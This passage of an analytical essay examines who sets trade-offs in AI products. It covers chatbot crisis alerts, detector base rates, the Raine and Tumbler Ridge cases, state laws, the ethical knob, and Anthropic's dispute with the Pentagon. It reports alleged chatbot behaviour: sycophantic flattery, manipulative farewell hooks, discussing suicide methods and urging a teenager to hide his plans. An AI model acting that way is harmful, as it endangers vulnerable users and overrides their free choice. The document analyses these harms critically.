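The second premise equates knowing what the product is with understanding its risks. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users attached emotional significance to their conversations even though they knew the chatbot was artificial. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, and the flattery influenced both groups about equally. A notice saying "you are talking to an AI" is honest, but it doesn't seem to protect users from sycophancy. Users would learn more if told that the company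 trains its chatbot on approval ratings, or that the chatbot's appeal tends to fade while users' attachment grows.

#### Minors

The argument doesn't cover children, because its first premise is about adults. This is a large exception, since Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Companies have to guess who is a child, and OpenAI has introduced software that predicts whether a user is under 18.

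The threshold rule for false alarms and misses applies here. If giving a teenager the adult version is nine times as bad as giving an adult the teenager's version, the software should restrict anyone with at least a 10% chance of being under 18. Nine out of ten people at that threshold would be adults. If they can easily prove their age, a false alarm does less harm, and the company can set the threshold even lower. But proving it may mean handing over an identity document, and someone who uses a chatbot for intimate conversations has good reason to hesitate.

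#### People in crisis

An adult in a crisis may want something they would reject when calmer. When someone with an eating disorder asks a chatbot to praise hunger, the request comes partly from the illness. Respecting adults' choices doesn't require a company to grant that request.

The company can't treat every sad user as incapable of choosing, because most people who want to complain about their day are competent to decide whom to complain to. As a partial solution, the company could let users choose, while they are well, how the chatbot should respond if they start to sound unwell, much as some psychiatric patients write down their wishes before an episode. Many users would never do this, so the company would still need a default for them. It would also have to decide whether the chatbot should ever alert somebody else.

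#### Attachment that the design creates

Someone who signs up for a companion chatbot may not foresee wanting to talk to it every night two months later. If the chatbot's design helped to produce that desire, the company can't simply cite it as proof that the user agreed to the design. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI companions, one participant was sad to be confiding in a chatbot and felt she had nobody else. Another had a romantic relationship with a chatbot character called Alaric, which tended to reply with emotional support and expressions of care. The researchers think these replies may have reinforced the participant's reliance on the relationship. Expressions of care may comfort the user, but they also imply that there is someone who cares, which nobody has shown to be true.

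All relationships change what people want, which is a fair reply to anyone who objects to attachment as such. A dog owner didn't consent in detail to loving the dog, and we don't usually think the breeder did anything wrong. But unlike a breeder, a chatbot company can keep adjusting the companion's behaviour each month to see which version the user finds hardest to leave.

A better test of a chatbot's methods seems to be whether users would approve of them if they knew about them, rather than whether users became attached. Many people would approve of a chatbot that remembers their birthday or has a gentle manner they picked themselves, but few would approve of one that hints at a secret whenever they try to log off. The consent argument, which defends a product by appealing to users' free choices, doesn't support these farewell tactics, because they work against the user's free choice to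 leave.

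## When a chatbot should alert someone about a user

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, including that they want to die or want to kill someone. The company has to decide in advance what its software will do in these cases. That can mean weighing the user's privacy against the user's life, or against the lives of people who don't know about the conversation.

| Response | Cost if there is no danger | How it can fail if there is |
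|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | None | The chatbot gives a harmful reply, and nobody else finds out |
| Show a helpline | Slight annoyance | The user ignores it |
| End the conversation | The chatbot shuts out someone who wanted to talk, or was writing a novel | A person in crisis is left alone |
| Tell a parent or friend | Lost privacy, perhaps a damaged relationship | The recipient is asleep, or is part of the problem |
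| Tell the police | A frightening visit, occasionally a dangerous one | The police see no grounds to act |

A company can combine these responses, for example by having the chatbot show a helpline number and keep talking. Under the threshold rule for false alarms and misses, the company should be more certain of the danger before calling the police than before showing a phone number.

### The therapist's duty

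Therapists faced a similar choice long before chatbots. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger, or should have recognised it by the standards of the profession. In 1985 California's lawmakers narrowed it to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The duty concerns danger to others, and in 1978 a California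 appeals court refused to extend it to warning the parents of a woman who had killed herself, partly because warning relatives would undermine the confidentiality that treatment depends on.

Unlike a therapist, a chatbot company may have only an email address for a user, and it can't easily tell a confession from a short story. A therapist knows who the patient is and can ask another question, phone a relative or arrange a hospital bed. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, while a therapist may see thirty patients a week. The duty in Tarasoff arose from the relationship between therapist and patient, and nobody at the company has agreed to treat the user.

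A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues in court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The comparison sometimes counts against the company, though. A therapist hears a client for an hour a week and relies on memory and notes. A chatbot company can store months of conversations word for word, including those at three in the morning, and use software to search them all for patterns.

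### Why most alerts would be wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent that week. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million, so if the rate has stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week show such signs.

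Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

correct alerts = 0.9 × 1,500 = 1,350

false alerts = 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

share of alerts that are correct = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%.

About seven in eight alerts are false, because people who aren't at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one. The detector also misses 150 people. For half the alerts to be right without the detector missing more people, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.14% of people who aren't at risk, down from 1%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, compares it to testing for a rare disease, and accepts some false positives in order to catch enough real cases.

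Human reviewers can raise the share of alerts that are correct. If they confirm 90% of the correct alerts and dismiss 95% of the false ones, 1,215 correct and about 500 false alerts remain, so 71% are correct. But this means strangers read the private conversations of more than 11,000 people, and the number of people missed rises from 150 to 285.

Reviewing every alert would also take roughly 21,000 full-time reviewers. With 900 million users, this detector would produce about 10 million alerts a week, and the estimate assumes each takes five minutes to check. A company with a small team can review only the most alarming cases, so its staffing budget partly determines who gets help.

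Planned violence against others is much rarer than suicidal intent, so it is even harder to detect reliably. Suppose one user in a million is preparing an attack. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false alerts for each correct one. A company that reported every alert would overwhelm the police.

In this calculation, a correct alert means only that the user did express suicidal intent. Most people who do so will not attempt suicide that week, and an alert won't save everyone who would have. A false alarm may slightly reduce the user's privacy, but it could also reveal a teenager's secret to hostile parents or bring armed officers to the door. A friend who has received two mistaken alerts may ignore a third that is real. When the detector misses someone who then dies, that person and their family suffer a far greater loss, but the detector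 in the example correctly clears about 6,600 people for every one it misses.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product.

The parents allege that OpenAI's software detected the danger and did almost nothing about it. According to passages quoted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded his age. A photograph he uploaded on his last night, which the parents say plainly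 showed what he intended, scored 0%.

If this account is right, better detection would have made little difference, because no score seems to have led to an alert or stopped a conversation. By the threshold rule, doing nothing about a user who is 90% likely to be in danger makes sense only if an unneeded intervention is at least nine times as bad as a miss. OpenAI's scores rated messages, and a message about self-harm doesn't prove that its writer is in danger. But it seems unlikely that anybody at OpenAI thought unneeded interventions were that much worse than misses. More probably, nobody had decided what should happen when a message got a high score.

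The parents also object to how the chatbot was told to respond. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that new instructions then told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". The parents think OpenAI made this change to keep people engaged.

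There is also a decent reason to keep the conversation going, since a flat refusal can leave someone in despair feeling rejected. OpenAI could have let ChatGPT keep talking to Adam while making sure that it never discussed methods and always steered him towards other people. His parents allege that it discussed methods with him and steered him away from other people. They say that when he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

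OpenAI denies causing the death. In a court filing described by Claims Journal (2025), it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used the chatbot, and had told it that people around him ignored his cries for help. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that the company also blamed misuse, citing terms that barred teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. The company also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

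Both sides could be right about the facts, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in the next. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The parents' lawyers point to test results in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions on single questions but 73.5% in longer exchanges. The 100 referrals also weaken the company's case. If dozens of referrals haven't changed anything, another is unlikely to, which is a good reason to try a stronger response.

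The case has not produced a verdict. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California joined it with eleven other cases against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge was in place (*Order Re*, 2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen such cases by July, and that lawyers expected at least 50. In August the judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No trial appears to have begun by early December.

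### Alerts to parents and friends

After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can alert a parent when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. The controls work only if the family has linked the teenager's account to the parent's. A teenager who doesn't want to be watched can open another account, and if the parents are causing the distress, alerting them may leave the teenager worse off.

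Adults got a similar option in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained reviewers look at the case, aiming to do so within an hour.
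4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. It contains no details of the chat.

This design reduces the harm from a false alarm at almost every step. The user chooses the recipient while well and gets a warning, and no one receives a transcript.

The warning gives a user who is determined to die a chance to remove the contact or stop typing. An hour can also be too long. The larger problem is that the feature is off by default. People who plan ahead and have someone to name will use it, while the loneliest users, who may be at greater risk, have nobody to name. OpenAI could ask every adult user once whether they want to name a contact. This would take each user a few seconds, and they could still decline.

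### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed herself. Six of the victims were under 14, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic.

OpenAI had known about her for eight months. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company wrote that its automated system had detected her account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether to refer it to the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen staff reviewed her posts, which it describes as scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police.

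Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user only if the posts showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI thought her posts did not show such a risk. It also defended its caution about referrals in general, arguing that a police visit can distress the account holder.

A lower threshold for banning a user than for calling the police is reasonable, since someone wrongly banned loses only access to a chatbot. But a ban mainly protects the company's service. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after she was banned, and OpenAI discovered it only after the police had released her name. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) covers the company's explanation. The ban did not protect the people she later killed, and OpenAI lost track of a user it already had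 reason to worry about.

A ban can protect a third party when somebody enforces it and knows whom it is meant to protect. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for several weeks after his ex-girlfriend said ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her. She knew she was in danger and could go to court, a chance nobody in Tumbler Ridge had.

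The Canadian government summoned OpenAI's leaders and demanded that companies pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI then changed its rule so that a user no longer has to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence before the company considers a referral, The Next Web (2026) reports. It has also set up a direct line to the RCMP, Canada's national police, and brought in behavioural experts to help assess cases.

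OpenAI told ministers that it would have alerted the police under its new protocols, according to The Logic. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the protocols are good, because the company wrote them with this case in mind. Under a looser rule, the company will also report more novelists, gamers and angry teenagers to the police. The old rule resembled California's law for therapists, which requires an identifiable victim. If the attacker's posts named nobody, even a therapist in California might have had no legal duty to warn.

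It is also unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack. A psychologist directly warned the campus police in Berkeley about the man who later killed Tarasoff, and they still let him go. But the police can do things that a software company can't, such as visit the house and find out whether there are guns in it. Someone who has worried a dozen reviewers seems a good candidate for that kind of check, even if an attack is much less likely than not.

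### The crisis rules in California and New York

Two American states have written crisis rules specifically for companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user mentions suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer that user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

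California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further in some respects. A company may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The company must publish the protocol, which must include referring users to a crisis service if they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, companies must also report every year how many referrals they made.

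Both laws require only a helpline referral, the mildest response in the table above apart from continuing to talk. Neither requires a company to tell a parent, a friend or the police, and neither deals with threats to other people. A referral is a sensible minimum because so many alerts would be wrong, and a helpline message does little harm to someone who doesn't need it.

But by OpenAI's account, ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 referrals, so it might have satisfied New York's rule. California's ban on harmful content comes closer to addressing his parents' complaint. California's reporting rule will reveal less than it seems to, because an official who saw only the total number of referrals couldn't tell whether many users were in crisis or the software flagged too many people who weren't. The detector in the example would lead to 11,335 referrals for 1,350 people at risk.

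Much of the legal pressure on OpenAI comes from broader laws. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued it, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists among the alleged harms that ChatGPT assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. Van Dort argues for a legal framework governing when companies must report threats like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

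### Whether people would stop confiding

The most serious objection to alerts is that they could defeat their own purpose. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't tell anyone. If it might, some will keep their thoughts to themselves, and the chatbot will be unable to discuss those thoughts with them or alert anyone.

Opponents of the Tarasoff ruling made the same argument about therapy, and some evidence supports it. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted duty-to-warn rules at different times and found that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment or hid their plans. This is one study of a rare crime, and states differ in many ways that affect murder rates, but it suggests that a rule meant to protect potential victims can lead to more killings.

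The objection depends on how many people would stop talking and on how much good the talking does. Let *d* be the share of at-risk users who stop confiding, *c* the chance that an ordinary conversation with a helpline referral saves one of them, and *a* the extra chance that an alert adds. If the detector catches 90% of those who still confide, alerts save more at-risk users when

(1 − *d*)(*c* + 0.9*a*) > *c*, which simplifies to 0.9*a*(1 − *d*) > *dc*.

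If one user in five stops confiding, an alert has to add only about 28% as much benefit as the conversation does, but if half stop, it has to add more than the conversation does. Nobody seems to have measured *d*, the share of users who stop confiding, for chatbots, and the formula leaves out the harm from false alarms.

The value of *c* is also in doubt. Unlike a therapist's patient, who loses treatment by no longer talking, a user who stops confiding in a chatbot prone to sycophancy may lose very little, and by the Raines' account their son would have been better off. OpenAI reports that a newer model gave acceptable replies in 91% of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. As chatbots improve at handling these conversations, people who are scared away from them lose more.

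The objection is therefore a strong argument against routinely reporting suicidal users to the police, which would frighten many people and often help none of them. It hardly applies to alerting a contact the user has chosen. It is also weaker when the user threatens somebody else, because the people in danger have no say in whether the conversation stays private, and a confession that nobody acts on does nothing to protect them.

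Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session, before the patient has disclosed anything. A chatbot company could do the same by stating, before a user's first personal conversation, what would lead a human reviewer to read it and whom the reviewer might call. Some users would say less as a result, but those who kept talking would know that their conversations might be read and reported.

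## Who has the authority to set the trade-offs

OpenAI wrote the rule under which its staff did not report the Tumbler Ridge attacker to the police. Canada's parliament could have imposed a different rule by law but had not, and the people of Tumbler Ridge, who had the most to lose, had no say. The question of who decides can therefore mean who actually picks a setting, who has the legal power to pick it, or who has a moral claim to pick it.

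People often shift between different meanings of "authority". A company may point out that no law forbids its setting, which shows that it has the legal power to choose but not that it ought to be the one choosing. A critic may correctly object that nobody elected the company's engineers, but the engineers still have to pick something if nobody else has set a rule. Having the right to decide also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a legislature can legitimately pass a foolish law.

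### Five candidates

Ideally, whoever sets the trade-offs would know what a setting will do, be accountable to someone for a bad choice, and share the risk. Sharing the risk matters because people tend to be more careful with their own lives than with other people's.

| | Expertise | Accountability | Bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | High on how the system behaves | To their employer | Rarely |
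| Companies | High, with crash and usage data | To customers, shareholders and courts | Mostly financial |
| Users | High on their own needs, low on the system | Hardly any | Most of it with chatbots, some with cars |
| Governments | Mixed, but they can hire experts | To voters and courts | Officials rarely do |
| Affected public | High on their own situation, low on the system | Hardly any | Yes |

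Uber's engineers were well placed to predict what would happen if a car waited one second before braking, but that gave them no special insight into how many false alarms are worth accepting to save a pedestrian. Uber could have overruled them, but a company listens most closely to its customers because they can leave, and pedestrians don't have that influence.

The people a machine endangers have the strongest claim to a say. But they can't simply set the trade-offs themselves, because they don't all share the same interests. If car passengers outnumber cyclists, a vote could let the passengers shift danger onto the cyclists. Public panels can collect people's views, but somebody still has to turn those views into a setting.

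### The ethical knob

The legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed in *The Ethical Knob* (2017) letting the user choose the trade-off. A dial in the self-driving car would run from altruistic to egoistic, with an impartial setting in the middle. It would control how much weight the passenger's life gets compared with the lives of others.

In a simple version, the passenger's life has weight *k*, between 0 and 1, and every other person's life has weight 1 − *k*. Suppose staying on course would kill *n* pedestrians and swerving would kill the passenger. The car swerves when

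*k* < *n*(1 − *k*), which simplifies to *k* < *n* / (*n* + 1).

At the impartial setting of 0.5, the car sacrifices its passenger to save two or more pedestrians. At 0.9 it does so only to save ten or more, and at 1 it never does.

One argument for the knob is legal. In many countries, a court may excuse someone who kills another person in an emergency to save their own life. A programmer who was never in danger can't easily use that excuse, but the passenger might. The knob also addresses the German ethics commission's worry that a programmer who programs a car to sacrifice someone takes the decision away from the driver.

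However, the excuse exists for people who act under immediate threat. Someone who turns the dial to egoistic in their own driveway is in no danger and is deciding in advance whom the car should kill.

The larger objection is that the dial controls other people's risk. A pedestrian can't see or change how an approaching car is set. Since many buyers want cars that protect their passengers, pedestrians could end up with less protection than almost anyone would approve of as a general rule. Charging selfish users more for insurance would help pay for the injuries, but the pedestrians still wouldn't have agreed to the risk.

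A regulator could limit the dial to settings between impartial and altruistic. Users could then give up some of their own safety but couldn't protect themselves at the expense of people outside the car. But a parent who picks the altruistic setting would also give up some of the safety of the children in the back seat.

User choice fits chatbots better because the user bears most of the risk. An adult who wants a colder or more talkative companion can usually choose one without endangering a stranger.

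### Illinois and AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois took the choice of whether AI may provide therapy away from companies and users. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars anyone from offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks like scheduling and notes, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

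Illinois clearly has the legal power to license therapists, and a reasonable moral claim to do so. Patients can't easily judge the quality of treatment, and some look for it when they are least able to shop around. A client's willingness to pay doesn't entitle an untrained person to practice as a therapist. The legislators also answer to the state's voters, who include the people the ban affects.

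It is less clear whether they chose well. Therabot's users improved more than people on a waiting list, and someone who can't afford a therapist may have no alternative to a chatbot. The ban doesn't distinguish a chatbot that has passed a clinical trial from an untested one. It also depends heavily on whether a product offers therapy, so a companion sold as entertainment probably remains legal even if people tell it their troubles. The state might protect users better by approving therapy chatbots that pass trials, as regulators do with medicines.

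### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With cars and chatbots, the government can arbitrate between companies, users and everyone else, but in war it is itself the user. The AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense have spent most of 2026 disputing who may set limits on the military use of AI.

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The department had asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop the limits and accept "all lawful uses".

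Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address.

In February the department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The argument was therefore mostly about who should make the final decision and what the department might want later.

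On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

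Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even for non-military work. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

### What the courts decided

The department relied on two laws meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

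| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by 2–1 |

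Both courts first issued temporary decisions. In March the California judge, Rita Lin, sided with Anthropic in the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, which protected the company while its case continued. On 8 April three judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation stayed in force, but the judges didn't decide whether it was lawful.

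#### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused Section 3252. She also found that this law did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

The government's only justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government didn't dispute, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left "trust" as its remaining reason. It also didn't seem very worried. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the memo's author emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing,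 "I think we are very close here."

Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier, and she didn't require it to buy Claude. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

#### The Washington ruling

A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic deliberately builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. In one instance in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

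The majority held that a supplier can pose a risk under this law without a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic may be unable to switch Claude off, but it trains every new version, and the department can't keep using an old one forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

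Because the two laws use different words, both readings could be right. The courts' views on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The majority in Washington found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had still awarded it a $200 million contract in 2025 (extract in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Henderson didn't address the question.

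#### Since September

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians have backed the request, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. The case was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

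Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude. About 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other models by early September, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

Both courts ruled on what the two laws and the Constitution allow the government to do to a company that refuses to drop its limits. Neither decided whether Anthropic was right to insist on its limits or whether the Pentagon was right to reject them. That moral question will remain open even if the full court reverses the September ruling.

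### The argument for the government

1. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the armed forces fight, within the law.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. Voters didn't choose the supplier and can't remove it.

The department should therefore refuse such limits in any system it relies on.

This argument holds even for people who distrust Hegseth or disagree with him. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Someone who thinks Musk shouldn't have had that power has a reason to worry about Anthropic's limits too, even if they like those limits better. The military buys from thousands of companies, and it couldn't plan a campaign if each one set conditions based on its own view of justified warfare. Executives can also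 change their minds. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions, and the public had no say in that either.

The department also says that Anthropic's leaders told it in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is the department's best point, because an officer under attack shouldn't have to wait for a software company to answer. Separately, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identify as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, but department officials began to doubt whether the software would always be available. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight.

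However, the word "lawful" supports the argument less than it seems to. The Pentagon writes much of its own policy on autonomous weapons and already allows some fully autonomous ones. A supplier that accepts all lawful uses therefore accepts whatever the department later decides to permit, unless Congress or a court stops it. Much of this work is also secret, so voters may never find out what they are supposed to be judging.

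Elections also give the government a weaker claim to authority over some people than over others. A family living beside a target abroad can't vote in the United States. Americans under surveillance can vote, but officials who could track every journalist and political opponent might make the next election less free, which would weaken the accountability that was supposed to justify their power.

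### The argument for the maker

1. Nobody has to help with something they have good reason to think unsafe or wrong merely because it is legal.
2. Anthropic's leaders have good reason to think this about the two uses they refused.
3. Their refusal leaves the department free to build such systems itself or buy them elsewhere.

Anthropic may therefore refuse, and may sell Claude for other purposes on that condition.

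A doctor may decline to take part in a legal execution, and few people would say the doctor had usurped the legislature. A company has no conscience, but the people who would have to design and train the system do. It would also be odd if Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude to the department at all but couldn't offer it with two exceptions, since the department gets more from a limited offer than from a refusal.

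Anthropic has different kinds of reasons for its two limits. Its objection to autonomous warfare is mainly about reliability, and a maker's expertise counts for a lot on that question. Anthropic has seen how its models fail, and it would be reckless to sell one for a task the model can't do safely. But the department tests models too, and if good tests showed that Claude could identify targets well enough, this reason would no longer hold. Anthropic would then need a moral objection, such as the dignity argument, to justify keeping the limit.

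The objection to mass surveillance is more of a political judgement about gaps in the law, a subject on which Anthropic has no special authority. It can decline without that authority, but it can't expect its judgement to bind other companies or the government.

The department could in fact go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If only one company could supply something the country needed to defend itself, its refusal would amount to a veto, and the government would have a stronger case for compelling it. Even then, forcing engineers to build a weapon they consider unreliable seems a poor way to get a reliable one.

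### How far each side's claim extends

The two arguments conflict less than the lawsuits suggest, because under both, the department could refuse to buy a product with limits it disliked and Anthropic could refuse to remove those limits. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The democratic argument supports ending the contract, and perhaps keeping Claude out of contractors' military work if officials honestly doubt that it will perform. It doesn't support forbidding a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. That measure put pressure on Anthropic without giving the military more control over its own operations. Henderson warned that the next supplier will also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. If refusing carries that risk, companies have little freedom to refuse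 in practice.

The maker's argument supports conditions that a company states before the sale, so that the customer can plan around them. It gives much less support to a company that lets an army come to depend on its product and then questions particular missions. If Anthropic wanted exceptions to its limits, it should have written them into the contract instead of leaving them to a phone call.

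Anthropic's refusal also gives the public limited protection, because it keeps Claude out of two uses but another company's model can take its place. Congress could set limits that bind the department whichever company it buys from. Congress also has a better claim to set them than either Hegseth or Amodei, because it represents a wider range of voters and has to pass its laws in public. Foreign civilians would still have no vote on those limits. Their governments can speak for them in treaty negotiations, but the United States opposed binding rules in Geneva.

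## Who answers for harm from a built-in choice

Whoever has the power to set a trade-off should normally have to answer for it. With machines, they often don't, because they are rarely present when the setting hurts someone. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The engineers who had made the car wait one second before braking were not there, and the only person prosecutors charged was Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel.

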